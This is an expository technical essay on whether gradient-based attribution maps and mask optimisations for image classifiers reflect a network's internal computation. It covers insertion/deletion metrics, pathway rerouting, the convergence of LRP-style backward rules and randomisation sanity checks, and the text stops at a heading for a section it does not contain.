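# Faithfulness of gradient-based explanations and edits to a network's internal activations

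## What it means for an explanation to follow the network's own computation

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in that series until the outputs fit many examples. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, we can't look up why a particular photograph received its label. Explainable AI develops methods for finding the reason.

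Many of these methods rely on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. Others alter the input, or the values inside the network, and measure how the output changes. Either kind of method can be wrong about how the network computed its output even when it is right about the output itself, because the altered network may produce the same label through steps that played no part in the original prediction.

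In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) list the people who depend on such explanations: developers looking for faults, regulators, managers and end users in areas such as healthcare and finance, and people who must establish whether error or negligence caused a failure. They warn that explanations produced after training, which make up most of the field, may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction.

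### Layers, activations and gradients

A network is a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. An image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with one score per class, and the layers in between consist of hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(z, 0)$, which gives zero for a negative sum and leaves any other sum unchanged. A hidden unit's output on a given input is its activation. The unaltered input is called the clean input, and the activations it produces are the clean activations.

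At the end, a function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The probability of "goldfish" can therefore rise because the goldfish score went up or because the other scores fell.

The gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all these rates in a single backward pass through the layers. At a ReLU, the backward signal passes through if the unit's sum was positive and becomes zero if it was negative. A unit that is off on the clean input therefore adds nothing to the gradient, even if it would respond strongly to a somewhat different input.

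The two main designs for image networks differ in what a "hidden part" is. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. Switching off a channel removes that pattern detector everywhere in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Its attention layers update each token with information from the others. Masking a token removes what the network holds about one place in the image.

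### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every input feature (for images, every pixel) a score for how much it mattered to the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, sort the methods that produce such maps by whether they use backpropagation, weighted activations or perturbation of the input. These are the ones that recur in the literature:

- Plain gradient maps, or saliency maps, score a pixel by the size of the gradient there. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify this by treating the class score as a linear function in the neighbourhood of one image.
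- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral image $x'$, often black, to the actual image $x$, and multiplies the total for each pixel by how far that pixel moved.
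- The Grad-CAM family weights the channels of a late convolutional layer, in the original version by the average gradient of the class score with respect to each channel, and sums them into a coarse heat map.
- Perturbation methods such as RISE need no gradient: they cover the image with many random masks and average the masks, each weighted by the probability the network gives to the class under it.

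The plain gradient can be zero for an input that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by summing gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$. The scores then add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at $x'$.

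These methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM usually explains only the computation from the last convolutional layer onward, which Rao and colleagues consider a much easier task than explaining the full network. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences in quality almost disappeared.

### Scoring a map by what it does to the output

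No one knows the true importance of each pixel, so a map can't be checked against it directly. One substitute is to check whether the map marks the object a person would mark. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that marks the road would then be correct but would score worse when compared with a human-drawn box around the car. They proposed two tests that don't rely on human judgement. The deletion test removes pixels, most important first, and measures how the probability of the class falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas and measures how the probability rises.

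Removing a pixel means putting something else in its place, and that substitute is the reference: black, a blur or a solid colour. In the notation of Zhang and McMillan's preprint *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), let $\phi$ be the probability of the target class, $M$ the map, $R$ the reference and $x \otimes S$ the image $x$ with the pixels in the set $S$ replaced by $R$. Let $u_q(M)$ be the top-ranked fraction $q$ of the pixels and $l_q(M)$ the bottom-ranked fraction $q$. With $\mathcal{Q}$ the list of fractions tried, the scores are

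$$V_{\mathrm{Ins}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \phi\big(x \otimes l_q(M)\big), \qquad V_{\mathrm{Del}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \phi\big(x \otimes u_q(M)\big).$$

At $q = 0.9$, for instance, the insertion test keeps only the top tenth of the pixels and the deletion test the bottom tenth. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of such scores, that the explanation is faithful to the predictor.

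The choice of reference affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region of pixels on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to a classifier, so the shape of the mask can add evidence that was not in the photograph. They used a blurred canvas for insertion, which reduces this problem. They used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it.

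### Output faithfulness and internal faithfulness

Both scores depend only on the network's input and output, so a masked image can get a high probability through any internal computation. Zhang and McMillan therefore separate two properties. Output faithfulness is the degree to which the features that a method marks as important control the output. Internal faithfulness is the degree to which they do so through the computation that produced the clean prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this computation the computational pathway, which is the sequence of hidden representations and feature detectors that supports a given prediction.

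Older papers mostly define faithfulness in terms of a network's output. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) define it as accuracy about the function the model has learned, and a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues go further and require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on every input must receive identical attributions, whatever their internals. Their appendix gives an example in which one network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and the other $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. Their outputs are always equal, but their hidden values can differ. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, but the hidden unit that takes $x_1$ as input has the value 3 in the first and 2 in the second. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the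 same attributions, as implementation invariance requires.

The axiom is reasonable for describing behaviour, since two networks that behave identically should not get different explanations because of an accident of training. But a map that obeys it cannot by itself show which of two functionally equivalent internal computations produced the prediction, so establishing internal faithfulness requires some evidence from inside the network.

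### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to compute by hand shows how the two properties come apart. It has two inputs, two hidden units and an output that adds the units together:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

When the clean input is (1, 1), the sum inside $h_1$ is 1, so $h_1 = 1$. The sum inside $h_2$ is −1, so $h_2 = 0$. The output is 1, and all of it comes from $h_1$.

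Masking $x_2$ with a reference of 0 gives the input (1, 0). The sum inside $h_1$ falls to 0 and the sum inside $h_2$ rises to 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the output is still 1, now entirely from $h_2$.

The gradient at the clean input does not show this. Only $h_1$ is active at that input, and it rises by 1 for each unit increase in either input, so the gradient is (1, 1). If the output kept changing at this rate, lowering $x_2$ by 1 would lower the output by 1. The table shows $x_2$ decreasing from 1 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1.

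| $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output extrapolated from the clean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The extrapolation is exact down to 0.5. Below that, $h_2$ becomes active and increases twice as fast as $h_1$ decreases, until the output returns to its starting value.

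The credit Integrated Gradients assigns here depends on the choice of reference. $h_2$ stays off along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and each input receives half the credit. Along the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for $x_2$ is −1 on the first half and +1 on the second, so the two halves cancel and $x_2$ receives no credit.

A map that ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ does better on both the insertion and deletion tests. With the output standing in for the probability, a reference of 0 and the fractions 0, ½ and 1, it has an insertion score of 2/3 and a deletion score of 1/3, and the opposite ranking has these figures reversed. The map correctly describes how masking affects the output, which is 0 without $x_1$ and still 1 without $x_2$. But it is misleading about the clean prediction, because $h_1$ weights the two inputs equally and would have been off if either had been missing.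 At the midpoint of the map's insertion curve, where only $x_1$ is present, the output comes entirely from a unit that was off when the network made the prediction being explained.

A perturbed input can reach the target output through hidden features that did not support the clean prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and report it in full-sized image classifiers when an optimiser searches for masks that maximise the insertion score.

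### Relying on an explanation

Whether the route matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Suppose the inputs are two sensor readings. An engineer who wants to know whether the system can run with the second sensor unplugged and its reading set to zero needs only the output at (1, 0), which the masking test gives. The masking test is not enough for an investigator who wants to know whether yesterday's result depended on the second sensor. The result did depend on it, since a fault that moved the reading from 1 to 0.5 would have halved the output, but a test at zero does not show this.

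Fixing a model can also depend on whether an explanation follows the network's own computation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The training images were skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the team added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps were useful because the classifier really used the features they marked, and the retraining gave some independent support for that. If the marked regions had affected the output only through detectors that were inactive on the original photographs, the team could have balanced the wrong attribute.

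Not every departure from the clean activations is a fault, since any mask changes hidden values and a test that forbade such changes would forbid masking. In the small network, lowering $x_2$ to 0.8 moves $h_1$ from 1 to 0.8 but does not change the route. Zhang and McMillan accept that every insertion step alters hidden states, and they allow that a small but truly discriminative part of an object can be a faithful explanation even when the rest of the object is gone. Masked images may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike natural inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that a score can drop under masking simply because the network was not trained on such images.

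According to Zhang and McMillan, the departure becomes harmful when the output no longer depends on the features that produced the clean prediction, or when evidence for the target class appears without any image content behind it. Researchers can measure how far the activations have moved at each layer, but that distance does not show whether either has happened. Ablation, which switches off chosen hidden units, tests the dependence directly. In the small network, setting $h_1$ to zero changes the clean output from 1 to 0 but does not change the output at (1, 0).

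## Mathematical results on what a gradient describes

Computing a gradient takes far less compute than switching off hidden units one by one. In a ReLU network, the gradient exactly describes the computation done by the units that are on at a given input, and it stays correct until a change in the input turns a unit on or off. Raw gradient maps look noisy, so many methods average gradients over several inputs or change the rules of the backward pass, and the resulting maps no longer describe only the original network's computation at that one input.

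### The gradient as a product of weights and gates

At a fixed input, a ReLU multiplies each unit's sum by a gate, which is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Let $W_l$ hold the weights of layer $l$, $b_l$ its constants and $h_l$ its activations, and let $M_l$ be a diagonal matrix with the layer's gates along the diagonal. With $h_0 = x$, each layer computes

$$h_l = M_l\,(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l),$$

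and a last vector of weights $w$ turns the top layer into a class score, $f(x) = w^\top h_L$. The gradient, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) write it in *When Explanations Lie*, is the same chain of matrices in reverse:

$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^\top M_1\, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_L^\top M_L\, w.$$

The weights are fixed after training, so the input affects this product only through the gates. Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum over paths, where a path takes one unit from each layer. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it if all its units are on, and zero otherwise.

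As long as no gate changes, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the gradient predicts the score exactly. But a gate depends only on the sign of a unit's sum. The gate is 1 whether the sum is 0.001 or 10, so the gradient is the same whether the unit is barely or strongly active.

A unit's gate changes when its sum $z$ reaches zero, which happens at a distance of $|z| / \lVert \nabla z \rVert$ from the input, where $\nabla z$ is the gradient of $z$ with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances, over all units with a non-zero $\nabla z$, is the radius of the largest ball around the input in which every gate stays fixed. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses this result and credits it to Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. For the two-unit network of the previous section, the radius at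 the input (1, 1) is about 0.35, and the first gate to flip belongs to the unit that was off.

When a single gate flips, the score stays continuous but the gradient jumps by a multiple of that unit's $\nabla z$. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (Satkiewicz, 2025) shows that the score constrains this jump only along the direction of the input. Two nearby inputs on either side of a flip have almost equal scores, so the difference between their gradients must be nearly orthogonal to the input (once the constants $b_l$ count as weights on an extra input fixed at 1). The gradients can differ in every other direction, and ordinary training does little to make them match because the difference hardly affects the score.

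One of Satkiewicz's examples subtracts one unit from another, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1^\top x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2^\top x)$, where $w_2$ copies some entries of $w_1$ and is zero elsewhere. When the first unit is strongly active and the second is barely active, the copied entries cancel, so the gradient is zero in those coordinates. A tiny change to $x$ that turns the second unit off restores those gradient entries to their values in $w_1$ but barely changes the output.

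### Selecting a pathway through the network

In the widest sense, the clean pathway consists of all the active units, but many of them have little effect on the score. One way to narrow them down is to prune the network, searching for the smallest group of units that still gives the original response. Khakzar and colleagues cite earlier work that removed about 87% of VGG-16, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, without changing the prediction. They then ask whether the remaining units are the ones that originally produced the prediction.

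Removing an active unit changes the sums in the next layer, and one of those sums may rise above zero and turn on a unit that had been off. To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues built a greedy algorithm to find irrelevant pathways. It scores each unit by $|a \cdot \partial f / \partial a|$, where $a$ is the unit's activation, then removes the lowest-scoring unit that is still on and recomputes the scores. A normal pruning algorithm would first remove the units that are off, since they score zero, but this one keeps them, so they can turn on later.

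When the greedy algorithm pruned 90% of VGG-16's units on 1,000 ImageNet images, about 69% of the units it kept had been off in the original network. The team designed the algorithm to go wrong, so this result shows only that the pruning objective allows such solutions. A result for Distillation Guided Routing, a published method that learns a strength for each unit's gate, is more relevant to practice. When every gate started at 1, about 8% of the units the method selected had been off in the original network, and random starting values led it to a pathway further from the original.

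Khakzar and colleagues propose to select units by their contribution to the clean response instead. One version of the contribution is the same product, $|a \cdot \partial f/\partial a|$, which estimates how much the score would change if the unit's activation were zero. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the unit, raising its activation from zero to $a$ in 50 steps and averaging the gradient on the way:

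$$c = a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha.$$

Both versions assign zero to a unit that is off. The method ranks the units of all layers together and keeps the top fraction, so with any threshold above zero, the selected pathway contains only units that are on.

The proof that this pathway is locally linear replaces every unselected unit with a constant equal to its clean activation, which has no gate to flip and passes no gradient. Each selected unit has a positive sum, so the input must move some positive distance before that unit's gate flips. Because there are finitely many units, the smallest of these distances is also positive. The reduced network therefore has no flips within some ball around the input and is linear there. Khakzar and colleagues use the reduced network's gradient as an attribution map, the "pathway gradient".

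This guarantee is weak because it sets no minimum size for the ball, and because the full network is also linear near any input where no unit's sum is exactly zero. The reduced network gives the same score as the full one at the clean input, but it omits every effect that a change in the input would have through the frozen units.

As further evidence for the selection, the team restricted VGG-16 to 2% of its units and optimised an image to raise the score. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based pathways produced images with recognisable figs, while most pruned pathways produced something like noise. The team also deleted the pixels that each map ranked highest, retrained the classifier on the rest and measured the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, two smaller image collections, the pathway gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM and much better than the same contribution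 formulas applied directly to pixels.

### Averaging gradients over other inputs

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a line from a baseline to the image. Different units can be active at different points on the line, so the total can include contributions from units that are off at the image. The map explains the difference in output between the baseline and the image, so changing the baseline changes which difference it explains.

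With a black baseline, for example, a dark pixel usually gets little credit, because its summed gradient is multiplied by its distance from the baseline, which is close to zero. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) illustrate this in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations* with photographs whose brightness or saturation they altered. With a black baseline, the maps missed the dark hull of a boat. A blurred baseline failed in a similar way on blurred photographs, and a noisy baseline gave erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object. The classifier itself may have none of these colour or texture biases.

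Their alternative computes a separate baseline for each image. They first change the network's parameters by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the image, producing a copy that assigns the label a lower probability. They then search for a fixed-size change to the image that makes the original network's class probabilities match the copy's. They use the altered image as the baseline for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

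If the baseline lacks the evidence for the class, confidence in that class should rise steadily as the input moves from the baseline to the image. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that confidence never falls. Across six architectures, their baselines scored between 0.89 and 0.99, and standard Integrated Gradients scored between 0.28 and 0.88. They also derive a bound on the error from replacing the integral with a finite sum. The bound is smaller when the baseline is close to the image and the output curves little between them. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly along the line, but in a ReLU network it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

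A shorter and steadier path probably crosses fewer gates, but the method does not ensure this. Choi and colleagues argue that matching the two networks pushes the baseline towards the linear piece of the network that contains the image. But their algorithm compares only class probabilities, and different hidden activations can produce the same probabilities.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, departs from the clean network in another way. The average of many gradients is the gradient of the average, so the expected map satisfies

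$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla \tilde f(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

SmoothGrad is thus a correct description of $\tilde f$, a blurred version of the network that nobody uses to make predictions.

### The explanation gap

A function such as $\tilde f$, which a method explains in place of the network, is a surrogate. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the training data $\mathcal X$:

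$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \big\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \big\rVert_2^2 \, dx.$$

The plain gradient has a gap of zero because it explains the network itself. For most other methods, nobody can write down the surrogate, so the team used the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the plain gradient as a proxy for the gap. To compute a map's expected frequency, they split the map into coarse and fine spatial patterns and averaged the patterns' frequencies, weighted by power. Grainier maps have higher expected frequencies.

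The table gives this difference, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images. The small network is a convolutional classifier for ten ImageNet classes. The team trained it once with ReLUs and once with a smooth substitute. ResNet50 is a larger convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) all alter the rules of the backward pass.

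| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, smooth | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| LRP | 0.005 | undefined | 0.019 | undefined |

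Grad-CAM had the largest difference on both big networks, and its difference on ResNet50 was about half the plain gradient's expected frequency of 0.263. On the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad's difference was slightly larger than Grad-CAM's. Replacing the ReLU with the smooth substitute reduced the plain gradient's expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.202, so the maps became less grainy without a surrogate. This helps someone who is about to train a network, but it does not explain an existing ReLU network, because the smooth network is a different one.

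Expected frequency is much cruder than the definition it stands in for, because two maps can have the same expected frequency and highlight entirely different objects. Integrated Gradients gets a small value even though it sums gradients from inputs with other gates, so a small value can't be evidence that a method used only the clean gates. Guided Backpropagation probably gets zeros simply because it alters the backward pass only at ReLUs, and neither the smooth network nor the transformer has any.

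### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Guided Backpropagation adds one operation to the usual backward pass. At every ReLU it also sets negative backward signals to zero, so that only signals in favour of the class continue towards the image:

$$r_{l-1} = W_l^\top \big[M_l\, r_l\big]^+,$$

where $r_l$ is the signal at layer $l$ and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative entries with zero. Relevance methods do something different. They start with the class score and divide it among the units of the layer below, then divide each unit's share again, until they reach the pixels. Under the $z^+$ rule, a unit $i$ passes its relevance to the units $j$ below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

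$$\text{share of } j \text{ in } i = \frac{[w_{ij} h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik} h_k]^+}.$$

Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the α1β0 version of LRP all use this rule. Its shares are never negative, so the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix at each layer. The complete map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance that enters at the top.

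Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The columns of a rank-1 matrix all point in the same direction. Multiplying the matrix by any vector gives a multiple of that direction, so the signal from the later layers can change the size or sign of the map but not its pattern.

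Two matrices are enough to see the effect. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B$ stands for the latest layer, so the backward signal passes through it first, and each factor of $A$ stands for an earlier layer. The first column of a product is the result when all the relevance enters at the first unit, and the second column is the result when it all enters at the second.

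| Product | First column | Second column | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 0.71 |
| $AB$ | (5, 7) | (5, 4) | 0.96 |
| $AAB$ | (17, 19) | (14, 13) | 0.996 |

After $B$ alone, the first input receives 25% or 67% of the total, depending on which unit the relevance entered through. After two more layers it receives 47% or 52%, and any non-negative mixture of the two starting signals gives a share between these values. The map is then nearly the same whichever unit received more relevance from the later layers. This happens because each multiplication by $A$ replaces the columns of the product with positive mixtures of $A$'s own columns, which confines them to a narrower cone each time.

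The condition on orthogonal columns matters for convolutional networks. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they share no non-zero position, which happens when parts of the image never mix. A 1×1 convolution handles each location separately, so the relevance converges at each location but not across the image. Overlapping 3×3 filters mix neighbouring locations, so the relevance also converges across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

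Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how close these networks come to the limit. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, sent both backwards and computed the cosine between the results at each earlier layer. A cosine of 1 means that the two results differ only in size or sign. They ran the test on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network.

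Every altered rule tested reached a cosine of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT and the LRP-z version of LRP. LRP-α5β4, which gives more weight to negative relevance, converged less strongly on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps. On the six-layer network, the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was already within a millionth of 1, so depth was not the main cause of the convergence. For one photograph, the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

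The theorem covers only the rules with non-negative matrices. LRP-α2β1 has negative entries, so its convergence is not guaranteed, but it did converge in the measurements. Sixt and colleagues found no proof for PatternAttribution, a method that corrects the weights for noise in the data, and relied on measurements. Guided Backpropagation and two related methods, Deconvolution and RectGrad, fail instead because their extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Nie, Zhang and Patel had already argued that Guided Backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input.

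LRP-z avoids this convergence because, in a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input. DeepLIFT backpropagates differences between the activations on the image and on a reference input, and it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. In a test without this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the affected methods, which is good evidence that the mixing prevents convergence. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM don't have the problem because they don't change the backward rules.

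### Randomising the network's parameters

Most of these failures were found with a check that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down, and compared the new attribution maps with the original ones. Randomising the last layer destroys the prediction, so a map that stays the same cannot have explained that prediction.

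According to Sixt and colleagues, Adebayo's team reported a failure only for Guided Backpropagation. Sixt's team repeated the check with more methods on VGG-16, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Scores for the converging rules stayed close to 1 even after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers, while the other methods' maps changed. Sixt's team also found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps exactly the same when the early layers were randomised as well.

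The check can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a method. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an LRP map but left its pattern intact, which a similarity index would count as a large change. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each map with both the original and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. Khakzar and colleagues call the check unfair to Grad-CAM because its maps have so few dimensions, and two coarse maps can look alike by chance. Randomising from the top down also leaves the activations of the early layers unchanged, so a map that properly uses them may keep some of its structure, and there is no set level of similarity at which a method fails.

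Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. One remedy for LRP applies LRP-z in the final, fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. Its VGG-16 maps did change under randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that the final layers could only strengthen or weaken whole regions, not alter the detail inside them. A map can also depend on every parameter and still include contributions from units that were off on the clean input, as Integrated Gradients does.

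Benchmarks based on the output can completely miss that a method ignores the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues cite published results from the test that removes pixels and retrains the classifier. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than a random ranking, and the test did not distinguish the two methods, although only Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers.

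### Softening the gates

Satkiewicz also changes the backward pass, but keeps the later layers involved. The forward pass stays the same, while the backward pass replaces each gate of 1 or 0 with a soft gate that depends on the unit's sum $z$, for instance $\sigma(z/0.3)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. A unit with a sum of 1.5 gets a gate of 0.99, one with a sum of 0.03 gets 0.52, and one with a sum of −0.3, which is off in the forward pass, gets 0.27.

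Satkiewicz calls the resulting map an excitation pullback, and in a February 2026 version a semantic pullback. The soft gates multiply along each path, so a path through ten barely active units, which counts fully in the ordinary gradient, keeps about a thousandth of its weight. A strong path interrupted by one weak unit gets part of its weight back. The map depends less on units close to their thresholds, but it also gives some credit to units that were off and contributed nothing to the clean output. In transformers, the 2026 version blocks the backward signal through the attention weights, so the map leaves out how the input affects where the network attends.

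The decomposition into paths is a proven identity, which implies that the ordinary gradient corresponds to the network's own gates and the pullback to softened ones. The claim that the pullback is more faithful to the decision depends on a conjecture that Satkiewicz calls the path stability hypothesis.

Under the hypothesis, each training input acquires a stable set of paths early in training. After that, the paths that are on vary around this set, and a model restricted to the set gives scores that correlate strongly with the network's. Another part of the hypothesis is that the soft gates approximately recover the set. If the hypothesis holds, the network behaves like a noisy version of a linear model with fixed features, and the pullback points roughly along that model's gradient.

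Satkiewicz expects the hypothesis to hold only in part, and notes that such a set always exists if it can form as late as the end of training. The hypothesis is therefore substantive only if the set must form early, but it gives no cutoff for "early". What counts as a strong correlation also depends on context. The 2026 version still leaves a systematic investigation to future work.

The evidence for pullbacks so far is pictures and benchmark scores. Moving an image a few steps along the pullback for another class produces recognisable features of that class. For example, with ResNet50 and the class "church", a boy's nose turned into a steeple. Ordinary gradients tend to produce noise in the same experiment. But clear pictures don't show that an explanation is faithful, as Guided Backpropagation demonstrated.

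The benchmarks compare a map with changes in the class score when parts of the image change. The faithfulness estimate removes blocks of pixels in order of importance and correlates each block's importance with the drop in the score. Monotonicity correlation compares the blocks' ranking by importance with the ranking of the squared changes in the score. Higher values are better for both measures. Double Pullback computes a second pullback after moving along the first, and Pullback Ascent takes several such steps. VGG is a convolutional network, and PVT is a transformer.

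| Method | VGG, faithfulness estimate | VGG, monotonicity | PVT, faithfulness estimate | PVT, monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.158 | 0.264 | 0.549 | 0.047 |
| Soft pullback | 0.553 | 0.449 | 0.382 | −0.048 |
| Double Pullback | 0.568 | 0.410 | 0.498 | 0.188 |
| Pullback Ascent | 0.632 | 0.334 | 0.502 | 0.111 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.100 | 0.516 | not tested | not tested |

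On VGG, all three pullbacks have a much higher faithfulness estimate than the plain gradient. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, has the best monotonicity on VGG, even though it relies on a backward rule that fails the randomisation check. On PVT, the plain gradient has a higher faithfulness estimate than any pullback. The monotonicity scores have standard deviations of 0.42 to 0.52 across images, so small differences between methods mean little.

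Soft gates did clearly improve infidelity, the squared error in using the map to predict how much a perturbation will change the score. It fell from 378 for the plain gradient to 54 for the soft pullback on VGG, and from 49 to 9 on PVT. A soft gate partly accounts for units that a larger perturbation would turn on or off, so the pullback plausibly predicts such changes better than the gradient does. It would then describe the network's behaviour around the input better, but show less exactly which units were on at the input itself.

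## Perturbations optimised to raise the score

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad compute gradients at inputs fixed in advance, whereas mask optimisers use the gradient to search for an input. They blend the image with a reference and adjust the blend until the class score is high and little of the image remains. The remaining part serves as the explanation.

Let $x$ be the image, $r$ the reference and $m$ a mask with values between 0 and 1. The blended image is

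$$e = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient ascent on the class score $f$ changes each mask value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}\,(x_j - r_j).$$

The mask can only move a pixel along the line between its reference colour and its own colour, but small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the gradient for each value had a size of 0.001 and the score kept changing at that rate, moving every value by 0.1 in the favourable direction would raise the score by about 15. Adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, work in the same way.

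The optimiser also recomputes the gradient after every step. The gradient at the clean image leaves out units that are off there, but once a step turns such a unit on, later steps can raise the score through it. An objective with only the class score and mask size does not penalise turning these units on.

### Explanations for classes that are not in the image

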